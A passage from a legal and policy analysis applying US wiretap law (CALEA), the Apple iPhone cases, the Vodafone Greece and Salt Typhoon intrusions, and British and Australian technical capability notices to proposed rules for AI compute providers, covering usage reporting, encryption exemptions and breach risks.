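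### What equipment makers had to supply

Carriers could choose their own designs but needed manufacturers to build them. Section 106 required carriers to consult their suppliers about current and planned equipment, and required manufacturers to offer the features carriers needed to comply. Manufacturers could choose how to engineer those features, and did not have to build a decryption feature for carriers that had no duty to decrypt.

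The House committee expected carriers to obtain compliant equipment mainly through ordinary contracts, specifying it in their orders, negotiating the price and paying for it. The committee thought that fines on manufacturers would normally be appropriate only if contracts failed, and that price regulation was unnecessary in a competitive market.

These assumptions are weaker for AI chips. A large telephone company could change switch makers, but NVIDIA dominates the market for AI chips, and a small cloud company has little power to make it add a meter. A compute law that required chip makers to supply such features would therefore also need to let someone review what they charge for them.

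### The Apple cases

The limits in section 103(b) apply to demands under CALEA. In 2015 and 2016, two cases about locked iPhones raised the question of whether those limits also affect demands under other laws.

The New York case began with a drug investigation in which agents had a warrant to search Jun Feng's iPhone 5s but did not have his passcode. Apple could bypass the lock on this model, and at least 70 times before, it had agreed to unlock phones if a court ordered it to. The government asked for an order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in aid of their jurisdiction that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The magistrate judge, James Orenstein, asked Apple for its views before ruling, and this time Apple objected.

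Apple and the U.S. government agreed that CALEA did not require Apple to unlock the phone, but for different reasons. Apple (2015) argued that Congress had already drawn "the bounds of mandatory law enforcement assistance" in CALEA. The U.S. government (2015) replied that CALEA covered data in motion, such as a call in progress, not data already stored on a phone. It added that even if CALEA were relevant, the statute concerned a company's capability to produce information, not the government's authority to obtain it. In a later brief, the U.S. government (2015) said it was not asking Apple to develop a capability it lacked.

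Magistrate Judge Orenstein refused to issue the order in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (February 29, 2016). He accepted that CALEA mostly concerns data in motion but noted that Congress had regulated stored data in other laws. Congress had required service providers to preserve records on request and companies to help with wiretaps and pen registers, but had imposed no similar duty to help with search warrants. He also found that Apple's iTunes and iMessage met CALEA's definition of an information service, which Congress had exempted from the capability mandate. He read these laws together as a comprehensive scheme and inferred that Congress had chosen not to make a company like Apple give this kind of help, though he called this conclusion "a close call".

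Orenstein therefore also held, more broadly, that the All Writs Act does not let a court grant what Congress has considered and declined to adopt. The government believed a court could order anything that Congress had not prohibited, expressly or by implication. Orenstein replied that under this theory, a court could grant the government a power even if every member of Congress had voted against it, because voting down a bill prohibits nothing. It would also let a court order carriers to provide the same help CALEA requires even if Congress had repealed the law because it burdened them too much. He also found that Apple was too remote from Feng's crime, the burden too great and the need too weak to justify an order.

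The inference from CALEA is weaker than the broader argument. The House committee still expected information services to cooperate with individual wiretap orders, so a service exempt from a capability mandate may still have to help in a particular case. This supports the government's distinction between capability and authority. Orenstein's best answer was that the duty to cooperate with wiretaps comes from a statute, and that no statute imposes an equivalent duty for search warrants.

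The distinction helped the government much less in California. On February 16, 2016, a federal court there ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on another iPhone so that the FBI could try passcodes until one worked. Apple did not already have this software, so the order resembled a capability mandate for one phone. Apple (2016) argued that the government could not use the All Writs Act "to circumvent CALEA".

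Neither case produced an appellate ruling. The FBI got into the California phone with outside help and dropped its request. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, the government appealed Orenstein's decision on March 7, but someone then supplied the passcode and the court denied the application as moot in April. A commentator at Just Security, a legal website, had predicted that the inference from CALEA would be the most important legal question in such cases, but did not claim to know whether Orenstein was right. A magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

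A compute law that copied CALEA's encryption exemption would leave the same uncertainty that CALEA does. A provider with no duty to decrypt under the new law might still receive an All Writs Act order to help with a search warrant. Legislators could prevent this dispute by stating whether the exemption also limits what courts may order under other laws.

### Five ways to hold the keys

Lu describes how the three largest cloud companies protect customers' data. Microsoft and Google encrypt stored data, and Amazon has encrypted new files in its main storage service by default since January 2023. Microsoft and Amazon also let customers keep control of their own keys, and all three companies offer confidential computing. The table applies CALEA's encryption rule to compute providers' most common arrangements for protecting data.

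| Arrangement | Would the provider have to decrypt? | What it could still report | What it could not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider manages the keys | Yes, because it supplied the encryption and has the keys | Customer, chips, hours, machine readings and, with a warrant, stored code and data | Files the customer encrypted before uploading them |
| The customer manages keys kept on the provider's system | Unclear | Customer, chips, hours and machine readings | Stored content, if the provider cannot use the key without the customer |
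| The customer keeps the keys on its own system | No | Customer, chips, hours, machine readings and the times when the machines requested a key | Stored content |
| Confidential computing | No | Customer, chips, hours, power draw, network traffic and any software hash the customer agrees to share | Code, data and model weights in use, and perhaps some detailed chip readings |
| Bare-metal rental with the customer's own encryption | No | Customer, machines, hours, power draw and network traffic | What the machines are running, or how busy each chip is, unless the customer cooperates |

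The keys make no difference to the billing records. A rule limited to customers' identities and chip-hours would therefore work in every row.

CALEA's wording is hardest to apply when the provider stores a customer's key in protected hardware, but the customer decides which programs may use it and can withdraw permission. A government could argue that the provider possesses the key because it owns the hardware. The provider could answer that none of its employees can extract the key or use it without the customer's permission. A compute law could settle this by defining possession as the ability to decrypt without the customer's help, using the provider's systems as they normally operate. Without the last condition, a provider that controls the software might count as possessing the key because it could perhaps rewrite the software to bypass the customer, much as the California court ordered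 Apple to do.

An exemption that covered only decryption would also protect compute customers less than it protects callers who encrypt their own calls. The carrier never handles those calls in readable form. But an ordinary rented machine has to decrypt data before it can train a model on it, even if the customer keeps the key elsewhere. The provider's software could in principle copy the readable data from the machine's memory without decrypting anything. The exemption would therefore have to cover taking content from a running machine as well. Confidential computing prevents the provider from copying readable data this way by keeping the data in memory encrypted.

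In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical machine with none of the provider's software running beneath the customer's own. The provider can usually still measure the machine's power draw and switch it off, but the customer controls the readings from inside it. Suppose an official asks whether a customer performed more than 10^26 operations, and the customer used 50 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips could perform 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. If the provider's own readings show utilization near 40%, the total is about 7.2 × 10^25 and the answer is no. Without reliable readings, the provider would probably have to answer "uncertain".

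The encryption rule would not settle whether a bare-metal provider has to install monitoring software to get those readings, because that is a question about design.

### Naming a function or a design

CALEA's design limit separates what a system must be able to do from how a company builds it. A rule that a provider must "be able to report compute used" specifies a function, which the provider could meet with billing records, readings from its machines or a method not yet invented. Requiring a particular tamper-resistant counter in every AI chip would instead dictate the design.

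Regulators can blur this line by making a function very specific. For example, a rule might require a usage total that even the chip's owner could not falsify, without mentioning any chip feature. A company that trains models in its own data center might have no way to comply except with a meter in the chip. The FCC's rule on dialed digits had a similar effect, because in practice carriers needed a tone detector to comply. Regulators can test a rule by checking whether companies could meet it in at least two ways with available technology, since a rule that only one product can satisfy in effect dictates the design.

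A location-check requirement can specify either a function or a design. A duty to show which country each chip is in specifies a function, and an operator could meet it with inspections, its own inventory or timing measurements. A duty to install firmware that sends signed replies to landmark servers specifies a design. A requirement that the chip itself be able to prove its location would be harder to classify. It leaves the method open but rules out inspections and inventories, and it moves the work from the operator to the chip maker.

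A ban on confidential computing would be the clearest violation of a limit like CALEA's, because it would prohibit a feature outright. It would also be hard to justify under CALEA's test for barring a service, which depends on whether the authorities have a reasonable alternative. They can get usage totals from billing records, and they can often ask the developer for training data. A milder rule might allow confidential computing only if the hardware also produced a signed count of the operations it performed, but that would still dictate part of the feature's design.

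Section 103(b)(1) of CALEA restrains law enforcement agencies, but the Commerce Department would probably write the technical rules for compute. A compute law that copied the section would have to name the department, or the limit would not apply to the agency most likely to want a chip feature. Legislators could still require a chip meter themselves, but they would have to debate and vote on it.

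### The case for and against an encryption exemption

The main objection to an exemption is that regulators would often learn who rented the chips, for how long and perhaps whether the customer was training a model, but not what the model was for. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal called for more than this, because it covered training runs for models that could help with malicious cyber activity. As Lu points out, the department did not explain how anyone would identify such models. A provider that could not see the code or data would have to rely mostly on its customer's description.

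A customer with something to hide would have a reason to choose the arrangement that reveals the least. Suspects already do this with telephones, since CALEA leaves them free to encrypt their own calls. But a wiretap on an encrypted call still shows whom the suspect called, and those contacts can give the police new leads. A customer's total compute usage gives a regulator much less to investigate.

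Without an exemption, providers would have to weaken protections that honest customers also rely on. They could not know in advance which customer an authority would ask about, so they would need copies of every customer's keys or a way around the hardware's protection. The British government made this kind of demand when it ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. An AI developer's data at risk includes its model weights. Confidential computing is valuable partly because it protects the weights from dishonest employees of the cloud company and from intruders who have taken over its systems. If a law required providers both to help secure AI models and to be able to decrypt them, the second requirement would undermine the first. Lu adds that forcing providers to write decryption tools would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech.

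A decryption exemption would hinder regulators less than it hinders the police, because a wiretap has to stay secret from its target and compute oversight usually does not. A regulator can go to the developer, which has the keys, and demand its training records or a signed test result under threat of a penalty. This would not work against a developer that lies, operates abroad or hides behind a shell company. Even then, the provider's records could show that a large, undeclared training run had taken place. That could be enough to justify suspending the customer or seeking a warrant, without anyone reading its data.

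The exemption therefore seems worth keeping if it covers only content. CALEA lets a carrier avoid the duty to decrypt by not keeping keys, and a compute provider might similarly try to avoid reporting by not keeping usage records. Measuring chip-hours does not require a key or weaken anyone's encryption, so the law should require providers to keep usage records under every arrangement.

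## The security risk of built-in access

Many computer security researchers oppose capability mandates because intruders could use a function built for the police. This worry does not depend on the police abusing their powers, so stricter rules on lawful authorization do not answer it. The argument has four steps:

1. A required access function adds a privileged path into a system, through which someone can copy or control what ordinary users cannot reach.
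2. Privileged paths attract skilled intruders, especially foreign intelligence services.
3. One breach exposes many people, because the same function reaches every customer.
4. A mandate can therefore reduce the security it is meant to serve.

Carriers already give engineers administrative access to switches for repairs, and an intruder who takes over that access can do great harm even without an interception function. CALEA's mandate adds a ready-made tool for copying calls unnoticed.

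The wiretap function itself may attract spies less than the second step suggests, because a carrier's ordinary call records are worth stealing whether or not the carrier can carry out wiretaps. But an interception system may also show whom the government is watching, which ordinary records do not.

The argument's third step is in tension with CALEA's requirement that carriers isolate one subscriber at a time. Intruders who took over such a function could listen to any subscriber, but probably not to all of them at once. The conclusion also needs more support, because wiretaps help the police prevent and solve crimes, and showing that a mandate harms security does not show that the harm outweighs this benefit.

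### Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005

The best-documented misuse of an interception function took place in Athens around the 2004 Olympic Games. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs it from testimony to the Greek parliament and technical records. Intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The switches copied the calls to other mobile phones the intruders controlled. Nobody has found recordings, so the number of calls the intruders listened to is unknown.

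The taps began in August 2004. Vodafone did not notice a problem until January 24, 2005, when a change to the intruders' software disrupted text messages and set off an automatic fault report.

Vodafone had never bought the lawful-interception option from Ericsson, which made its switches, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 had installed the part of the software that copies calls. Vodafone did not have the companion program that manages authorized requests, so it had no list of authorized taps to compare with the ones running. The Greek decree on interception procedures took effect on March 10, 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove the intruders' software.

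The case supports the first two steps of the argument, because the intruders used a dormant interception function to reach some of the most valuable targets in the country. It is weaker evidence against mandates, because the function came with a product upgrade and Vodafone was not using it for lawful wiretaps. The operation also took great skill and perhaps an insider's help, though investigators found no conclusive evidence of such help.

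Poor record-keeping then hampered the investigation. An upgrade erased access logs, Vodafone destroyed visitor books under its normal retention policy, and the switches kept transaction logs for only five days because billing data needed the space. Removing the software probably also warned the intruders. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006, but investigators had not identified the culprits when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their article.

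Spinellis later noted that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin saw the affair as evidence that interception interfaces become attractive targets, though Bellovin emphasized logging and sound procedures more.

### Experts' reports against extending CALEA

In 2006 Bellovin and Blaze wrote a report with Vinton Cerf, Whitfield Diffie, Susan Landau and others for a technology trade association, *Security Implications of Applying the Communications Assistance to Law Enforcement Act to Voice over IP*. They considered internet calls fairly easy to tap if the caller used a fixed connection and one company controlled the route. But if the caller moved between networks, one company might set up the call while others carried the voice. The companies would then have to cooperate almost immediately on an order that some of them could not easily verify. The report concluded that extending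 interception much beyond the easy case would either sacrifice the internet's flexibility or create serious security risks.

In *CALEA II* (2013), a second group, again including Blaze and Landau, opposed the FBI's plan to extend CALEA to internet communication services. Some of these services connected users directly, without a central switch, so a provider might have had to put the wiretap function in the software on each user's device. The group warned that intruders could exploit this function and that suspects could move to software without it.

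The 2006 report's concern about coordination applies less to compute, because a cloud company controls its own machines and can account for them without other companies' help. The 2013 report is more relevant to features inside AI chips. A flaw in a feature built into every chip would affect every operator at once, and the chip maker might not be able to fix it with a software update.

### Salt Typhoon

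Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group whose intrusions into US telephone and internet companies became public in the fall of 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group breached at least nine US providers. Jacobs's *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* cites investigators' estimate of more than 200.

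The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the main official finding in a joint statement on November 13, 2024. They confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics (CISA, 2024). The intruders had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. The agencies did not name the systems that held this information.

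At a background briefing in December 2024, a senior FBI official confirmed that the intruders had accessed carriers' CALEA systems but said these were not necessarily their way in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two companies, the intruders had explored other parts of the network first. The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems* quotes officials at the same briefing calling the wiretap system "one of several targets". However, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (updated January 2025) still attributes the targeting of interception systems to press reports and describes the specific systems as undisclosed.

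| Question | What officials have said | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the intruders reach interception systems? | Yes, according to the FBI official | At how many carriers |
| Did they enter the networks that way? | Not necessarily, and at two companies they were elsewhere first | Their route at the other companies |
| What did they obtain? | Large numbers of call records, some calls and texts, and some information covered by court orders | Whether they used the interception function itself to listen |
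| Did they see foreign-intelligence surveillance? | CALEA systems also handle orders under Title I of FISA | Which intelligence systems they reached, including any for section 702 |
| Have they gone? | CISA could not say so with certainty in December 2024 | Whether carriers have since removed them completely |

These findings do not support the strongest claims about CALEA's role. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote in EPIC (2025) that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system CALEA required. The FBI's account of the two companies contradicts this as a general explanation of the intrusions. The FCC later attributed the attacks to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Carriers without interception systems could have had the same weaknesses and lost the same call records.

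The intrusions still support a narrower claim, because the intruders did move on to the interception systems once inside and may have learned whom US agencies were watching. China could use that information to protect its spies or feed investigators false leads. The evidence for the third step is mixed. According to media reports, the intruders accessed the communications of about 150 people, which is close to the number in Athens. The loss of call records, which a carrier keeps for ordinary business reasons, was much larger.

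Outsiders have struggled to establish more. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint that AT&T and Verizon refused to release security reviews they had cited as evidence that their networks were safe. Senator Mark Warner said in December 2025 that intelligence agencies were giving him conflicting assessments of whether the intruders still had access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025).

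The government's own systems are also targets. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) report in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* that on February 17, 2026, the FBI detected suspicious activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and intelligence surveillance warrants. Thomas (2026) adds in *FBI Warns Congress* that the affected system held pen-register results and personal information about people under investigation, and that the intruders got in through an outside vendor. News outlets named China as the suspect, but the FBI had not publicly confirmed this. Even perfect security at a carrier could not have prevented this breach, because the information was already on the FBI's network.

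### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Section 105 sets out who may start a wiretap, and the FCC inferred from its word "only" that carriers must prevent interception by anyone else, including foreign hackers. It reasoned that even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if intruders can reach it through the company's other systems. Carriers would therefore probably need to take basic precautions across the whole company, such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication and fixing known flaws.

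Lide's *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling* describes a rule the FCC proposed at the same time, which would have required a wider group of communications companies to write security plans and certify them every year. Two commissioners dissented, including Brendan Carr, who became chairman a few days later.

Three trade associations asked the FCC to rescind the ruling. In July, EPIC and staff from Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute, two policy groups, met with the FCC to defend it, as EPIC (2025) recounts. On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rule. The majority gave four main reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025):

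- The FCC can enforce its own rules under CALEA, but only courts can enforce the statute directly. A new duty therefore needed a rulemaking with public comment.
- Section 105 covers interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, not the security of its entire network.
- Courts generally define interception as capturing a communication while it is being transmitted, so the section does not protect stored information.
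- The ruling was vague and treated all carriers alike, whereas voluntary cooperation had already led carriers to fix flaws faster, tighten access and share more information about threats.

Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She read section 105 as imposing a security duty and objected that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers. She argued that if the lack of public comment was the problem, the FCC could have held a proper rulemaking, which her colleagues had declined to do when she proposed it. She also pointed out that the other security requirements the majority listed had not prevented the attack.

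The majority's reading of "switching premises" is closer to the statute's wording. But it leaves a security gap, because at the two companies the FBI described, the intruders reached the interception systems from other parts of the network. The majority's reading also excludes stored call records, which the intruders took in large numbers. The FCC's older rules on who may start a tap and what records to keep remain in force. CALEA requires carriers to build a sensitive function but, as the FCC now reads it, does not require them to secure the rest of the network.

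Congress had not closed this gap by the fall of 2026. On September 24, Senators Warner and Ted Cruz announced a bill that would have a working group of companies and agencies write security practices within 18 months and update them at least every two years. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reports that both the practices and certification by outside assessors would be voluntary. A compute law could avoid the dispute by stating a security duty explicitly, applying it to every system that connects to the required function, and naming the agency that enforces it.

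### What a breach would expose at a compute provider

There appears to be no public case of anyone breaching an oversight function at a compute provider. The ranking below, from most to least harmful breach, is therefore a judgment based on what each function would hold or control.

| Capability | What an intruder could do | Can the victim recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel into customers' memory | Copy model weights, code and training data | No, the thief keeps the copies |
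| Remote stop function | Halt training runs and services | Mostly, once the provider restarts them |
| Detailed machine readings | Infer what kind of work a customer runs and when | Not fully, but the information becomes outdated |
| Log of chip-hours | Learn how much each customer computes, or falsify the totals | Mostly, if the provider keeps a separate copy |

Every step of the security argument applies to a channel into memory. It would create a way around protections such as confidential computing, give access to some of the most valuable files in the industry, and work on every customer's machines. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about 13 minutes, possibly before anyone responded to an alarm. The developer could not recall the stolen model, and the thief could run it without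 safeguards.

A remote stop function could let an intruder interrupt service rather than steal secrets. Cloud companies can already suspend customers, so legally requiring them to do so on order would add little risk if their employees handled each order. The risk would grow if a government office could send stop commands directly to the machines. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, an intruder who used that connection to halt 500,000 chips for a day would waste $24 million of computing, and businesses that depended on the halted services would lose more.

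The order of the first two rows depends on how far the stop function reaches. In a war or a financial crisis, a foreign government might prefer shutting down services to stealing models. A licensing system inside the chips could let an intruder disable machines at many companies, and a provider might not be able to restart them without the chip maker's help. Such a system could deserve first place.

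The argument is weakest for chip-hour logs, because providers already keep them for billing. A breach could still reveal a developer's plans or show that a government contractor had started a large project. It would do more harm if a law required every provider's logs to be stored in one database. Falsified logs could also defeat oversight, for example by keeping a developer's recorded total below a reporting threshold.

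### Which safeguards address which risks

Separation means keeping the oversight system apart from the provider's ordinary networks and giving the authority no direct connection to it. This makes it harder for intruders to get from an employee's email account to the stop function, in the way that Salt Typhoon moved through two carriers' networks to their CALEA systems. Separation gives less protection against a dishonest employee or a flaw in the supplier's software.

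Human activation is most useful for the stop function. A provider could require two employees to approve each order after contacting the authority using contact details already on file, but the system must be unable to act without their approval. In Athens, the taps ran without any operator's approval because the intruders had bypassed the program that handled approvals. An hour's delay for approval hardly matters for a training run that lasts months, but it could matter a lot if AI agents were attacking another company. A limit on how much one order can stop would reduce the damage from a forged order without slowing a genuine one.

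Audit logs can shorten a breach and show what happened, but they do not prevent one. The most useful check compares authorized requests with what the system did, a comparison Vodafone could not make. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer, since intruders who control a system can also change its records. Many of the systems that Salt Typhoon breached lacked proper logging. A separate signed copy of chip-hour totals would help detect falsification, but even a perfect log would only confirm the loss if model weights were stolen.

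Limiting the data a provider shares reduces the harm if the other safeguards fail. An hourly log of one customer's usage contains 2,160 entries for a 90-day quarter, while the compute query described earlier would produce a single answer of yes, no or uncertain. If the provider gave the authority only that answer, a breach like the FBI's in 2026 would reveal little about the customer's work. This safeguard does not help with the stop function, which is dangerous because of what it controls. It also cannot make a general channel into memory safe, because the purpose of that channel is to give access to content, so not requiring one is the better protection.

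Even minimal answers leave a sensitive record of whom the authority asked about. A developer that obtained this record could learn that it was under suspicion and move its work to another provider. The authority and the provider could encrypt their copies and keep them offline when not in use. Inspectors would need the copies to check for misuse, so the law would have to set a retention period rather than allow deletion after each query.

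## Individual notices in the United Kingdom and Australia

CALEA puts the same duty on every telecommunications carrier, whether or not the police have ever needed that carrier's help. The United Kingdom and Australia also let the government order a named company to build or keep a capability, through a technical capability notice (TCN). The government chooses which companies receive a notice and what capability each must have. As under CALEA, agencies still need a warrant or another authorization to obtain a particular person's data.

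### How a British notice works

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows a government minister, usually the Home Secretary, to give a notice to a telecommunications or postal operator, or to anyone planning to become one. The operator may be outside the United Kingdom, and the notice may require it to act abroad.

A minister can impose only obligations listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. Some closely resemble section 103 of CALEA. A notice may require an operator to be able to hand over the communications that a warrant covers and no others, in a form that lets an agency match them to the related data, and to be able to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. Unlike CALEA, British law does not expressly exempt a company that kept no key, although the minister must consider whether removing the encryption is technically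 feasible and what it would cost. Under the draft regulations, a telecommunications company that serves 10,000 people or fewer is exempt from some obligations, including those for interception.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The minister consults the company and considers the likely benefits, the number of users, technical feasibility, cost and other effects.
2. The minister decides that the notice is necessary for the company to be able to help with warrants or data requests, and that what it requires is proportionate to the aim.
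3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews both conclusions. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to decide.
4. The minister gives the company the notice, with a reasonable period for each change.
5. The company must comply, and must not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission.

The proportionality test should take other users' security into account. A notice that helped police read a few suspects' files but exposed millions of people to hackers would be hard to justify. However, the commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, and so checks whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable rather than making a new decision. Open Rights Group's *Response to Consultation on Regulations of Technical Capability Notices* also objected that it was unclear what technical support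 commissioners would have.

A company can refer a notice back to the minister for review and does not have to comply with the disputed part during the review. A Technical Advisory Board considers the engineering and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. The minister can then revoke the notice, or change or confirm it with the chief commissioner's approval.

The government must contribute to companies' compliance costs. Part 9 of the act, *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, lets the minister set the amount, but it "must never be nil". A company could still pay most of its costs.

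Parliament amended these rules in 2024:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Freeze during a review | The company must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help the authorities |
| Expiry | A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it, with a commissioner's approval, or adds requirements to it |
| Review deadlines | Regulations set time limits for the review, though the minister can sometimes extend them |
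| Advance warning of changes | The minister can order a company that has assisted the authorities to report specified changes before making them |
| Wider definition of an operator | The act covers a company whose system is entirely abroad if another company uses it to serve people in the UK |

The expiry date is a useful safeguard that CALEA lacks. The freeze favors the government, because a company that disputes a notice may be unable to introduce stronger encryption during the review. CALEA, by contrast, bars law enforcement agencies from prohibiting a service or feature. An order for advance warning does not need a commissioner's approval.

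### The Apple case

Apple's iCloud stores customers' photos, notes and device backups. By default, Apple keeps the encryption keys and can answer a valid legal request. Customers who turn on the optional Advanced Data Protection feature hold the keys to most of this data themselves, so Apple cannot read it.

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a notice about encrypted cloud backups. The Washington Post reported it on February 7. Later that month Apple stopped offering end-to-end encrypted backups to new users in Britain. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that iMessages, FaceTime calls, saved passwords and health data remained end-to-end encrypted. Apple said it had never built a back door and never would, but withdrawing the feature gave the government part of what it wanted, since Apple can read new British users'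 backups. Those users also lost a protection against hackers before any court had ruled on the notice.

Apple challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. On April 7, 2025, Singh and Johnson (2025) rejected this in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* and allowed the public to know who the parties were and what the dispute was about. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty then brought their own claim with two individuals.

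The tribunal planned to decide the legal questions on "assumed facts", which would let it hear much of the case in public without confirming that the notice existed. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026 and refused WhatsApp's request to take part. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, under the assumed facts that emerged in August 2025, the duty covered iCloud users everywhere, including those who had never turned on Advanced Data Protection. On those facts, police and intelligence agencies would still have needed warrants for particular people, organizations or premises, and the notice did not permit bulk surveillance. Because these facts were assumed for the purpose of argument, they are weaker evidence than the text of the notice would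 be.

US officials objected that the notice threatened Americans' privacy. On August 19, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. On October 1, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, and Privacy International describes its reported target as "British users". The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report, dates the second notice to July. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, but the campaign groups continued theirs.

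The government still would not confirm that any notice existed. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a February decision by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, upheld this refusal under freedom of information law. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Before a hearing that September, two members of the US Congress complained to the tribunal that the British government had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but not Congress.

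On November 19, 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled that the tribunal could publicly confirm the notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized briefings to newspapers while the Home Office refused to comment. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about the notice. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) notes that the government had produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had damaged national security.

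The ruling did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and its contents remain secret. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's five arguments:

- The power does not extend to interception outside the UK.
- The act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers.
- The government did not consult Apple properly.
- The notice interferes disproportionately with human rights.
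- The government treated Apple differently from other technology companies.

The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable in the UK after the ruling. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years. But 22 months after the first notice, no court had decided whether the government could demand this particular capability.

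### Australia's three instruments

In December 2018 Australia's Parliament amended the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (2023 compilation) to add three ways of obtaining technical help from companies. Only one of them, the capability notice, can force a company to build something new.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it asks for | May the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a police or intelligence agency | Help, which may include building something new | Yes |
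| Technical assistance notice | The head of a police agency or of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency | Help the company can already give | No |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | A new means of giving help later | No |

In Australia, the official who issues a compulsory notice must be satisfied that it is reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. Before issuing a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. The assessment provides technical advice from outside the government, but no judge has to approve the notice, whereas in Britain a judge must. Companies normally recover their reasonable costs but make no profit. Anyone who discloses a notice without authorization can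 face five years in prison.

Unlike Britain, Australia also prohibits any request or notice that would lead a company to build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one. The ban covers new decryption capabilities and changes that would make encryption less effective for users generally.

Critics have disputed what "systemic" means. The act defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology", and excludes any that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Parliament did not define "class of technology". All smartphones are presumably a class, but it is less clear whether all phones of one model are, or all customers of one messaging service.

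Suppose an agency wants a company to send altered software to one suspect's phone. The government can argue that the weakness affects only that phone. Security researchers can answer that the company would have to create software that could work on other phones and that a thief could copy. The act partly deals with this by also prohibiting a targeted weakness that would probably jeopardize other people's information. But whether a request is prohibited still depends on predicting how well the company could control the software.

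In 2020 James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, reviewed the powers. He considered them necessary but recommended moving approval of compulsory notices from agency heads and the Attorney-General to a new tribunal division led by a retired judge. He also recommended defining systemic weakness more clearly, with examples of what the law prohibited. Independent approval would have brought Australia closer to the British system.

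According to the first government reports on the powers, police made seven voluntary requests in 2018–19 and eleven in 2019–20, with no compulsory notices in either year. These figures are too old to show current practice, and they exclude the intelligence agencies, whose use of the powers is mostly secret. Low use of compulsory notices is also hard to interpret, because a company may agree to a "voluntary" request when it knows an order could follow.

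### Notices compared with a general mandate

| Issue | CALEA | Individual notices |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | Every carrier has the same basic duties, with some room for exemptions | The government can fit the duty to one company's systems |
| Speed | Industry-wide standards took years | The government can act without a new standard, but a company can contest the notice |
| Public scrutiny | The duties are public, and anyone can petition over the technical standard | The recipient usually cannot discuss the notice |
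| Consistency | Competitors face the same rules | Similar companies may have different duties |
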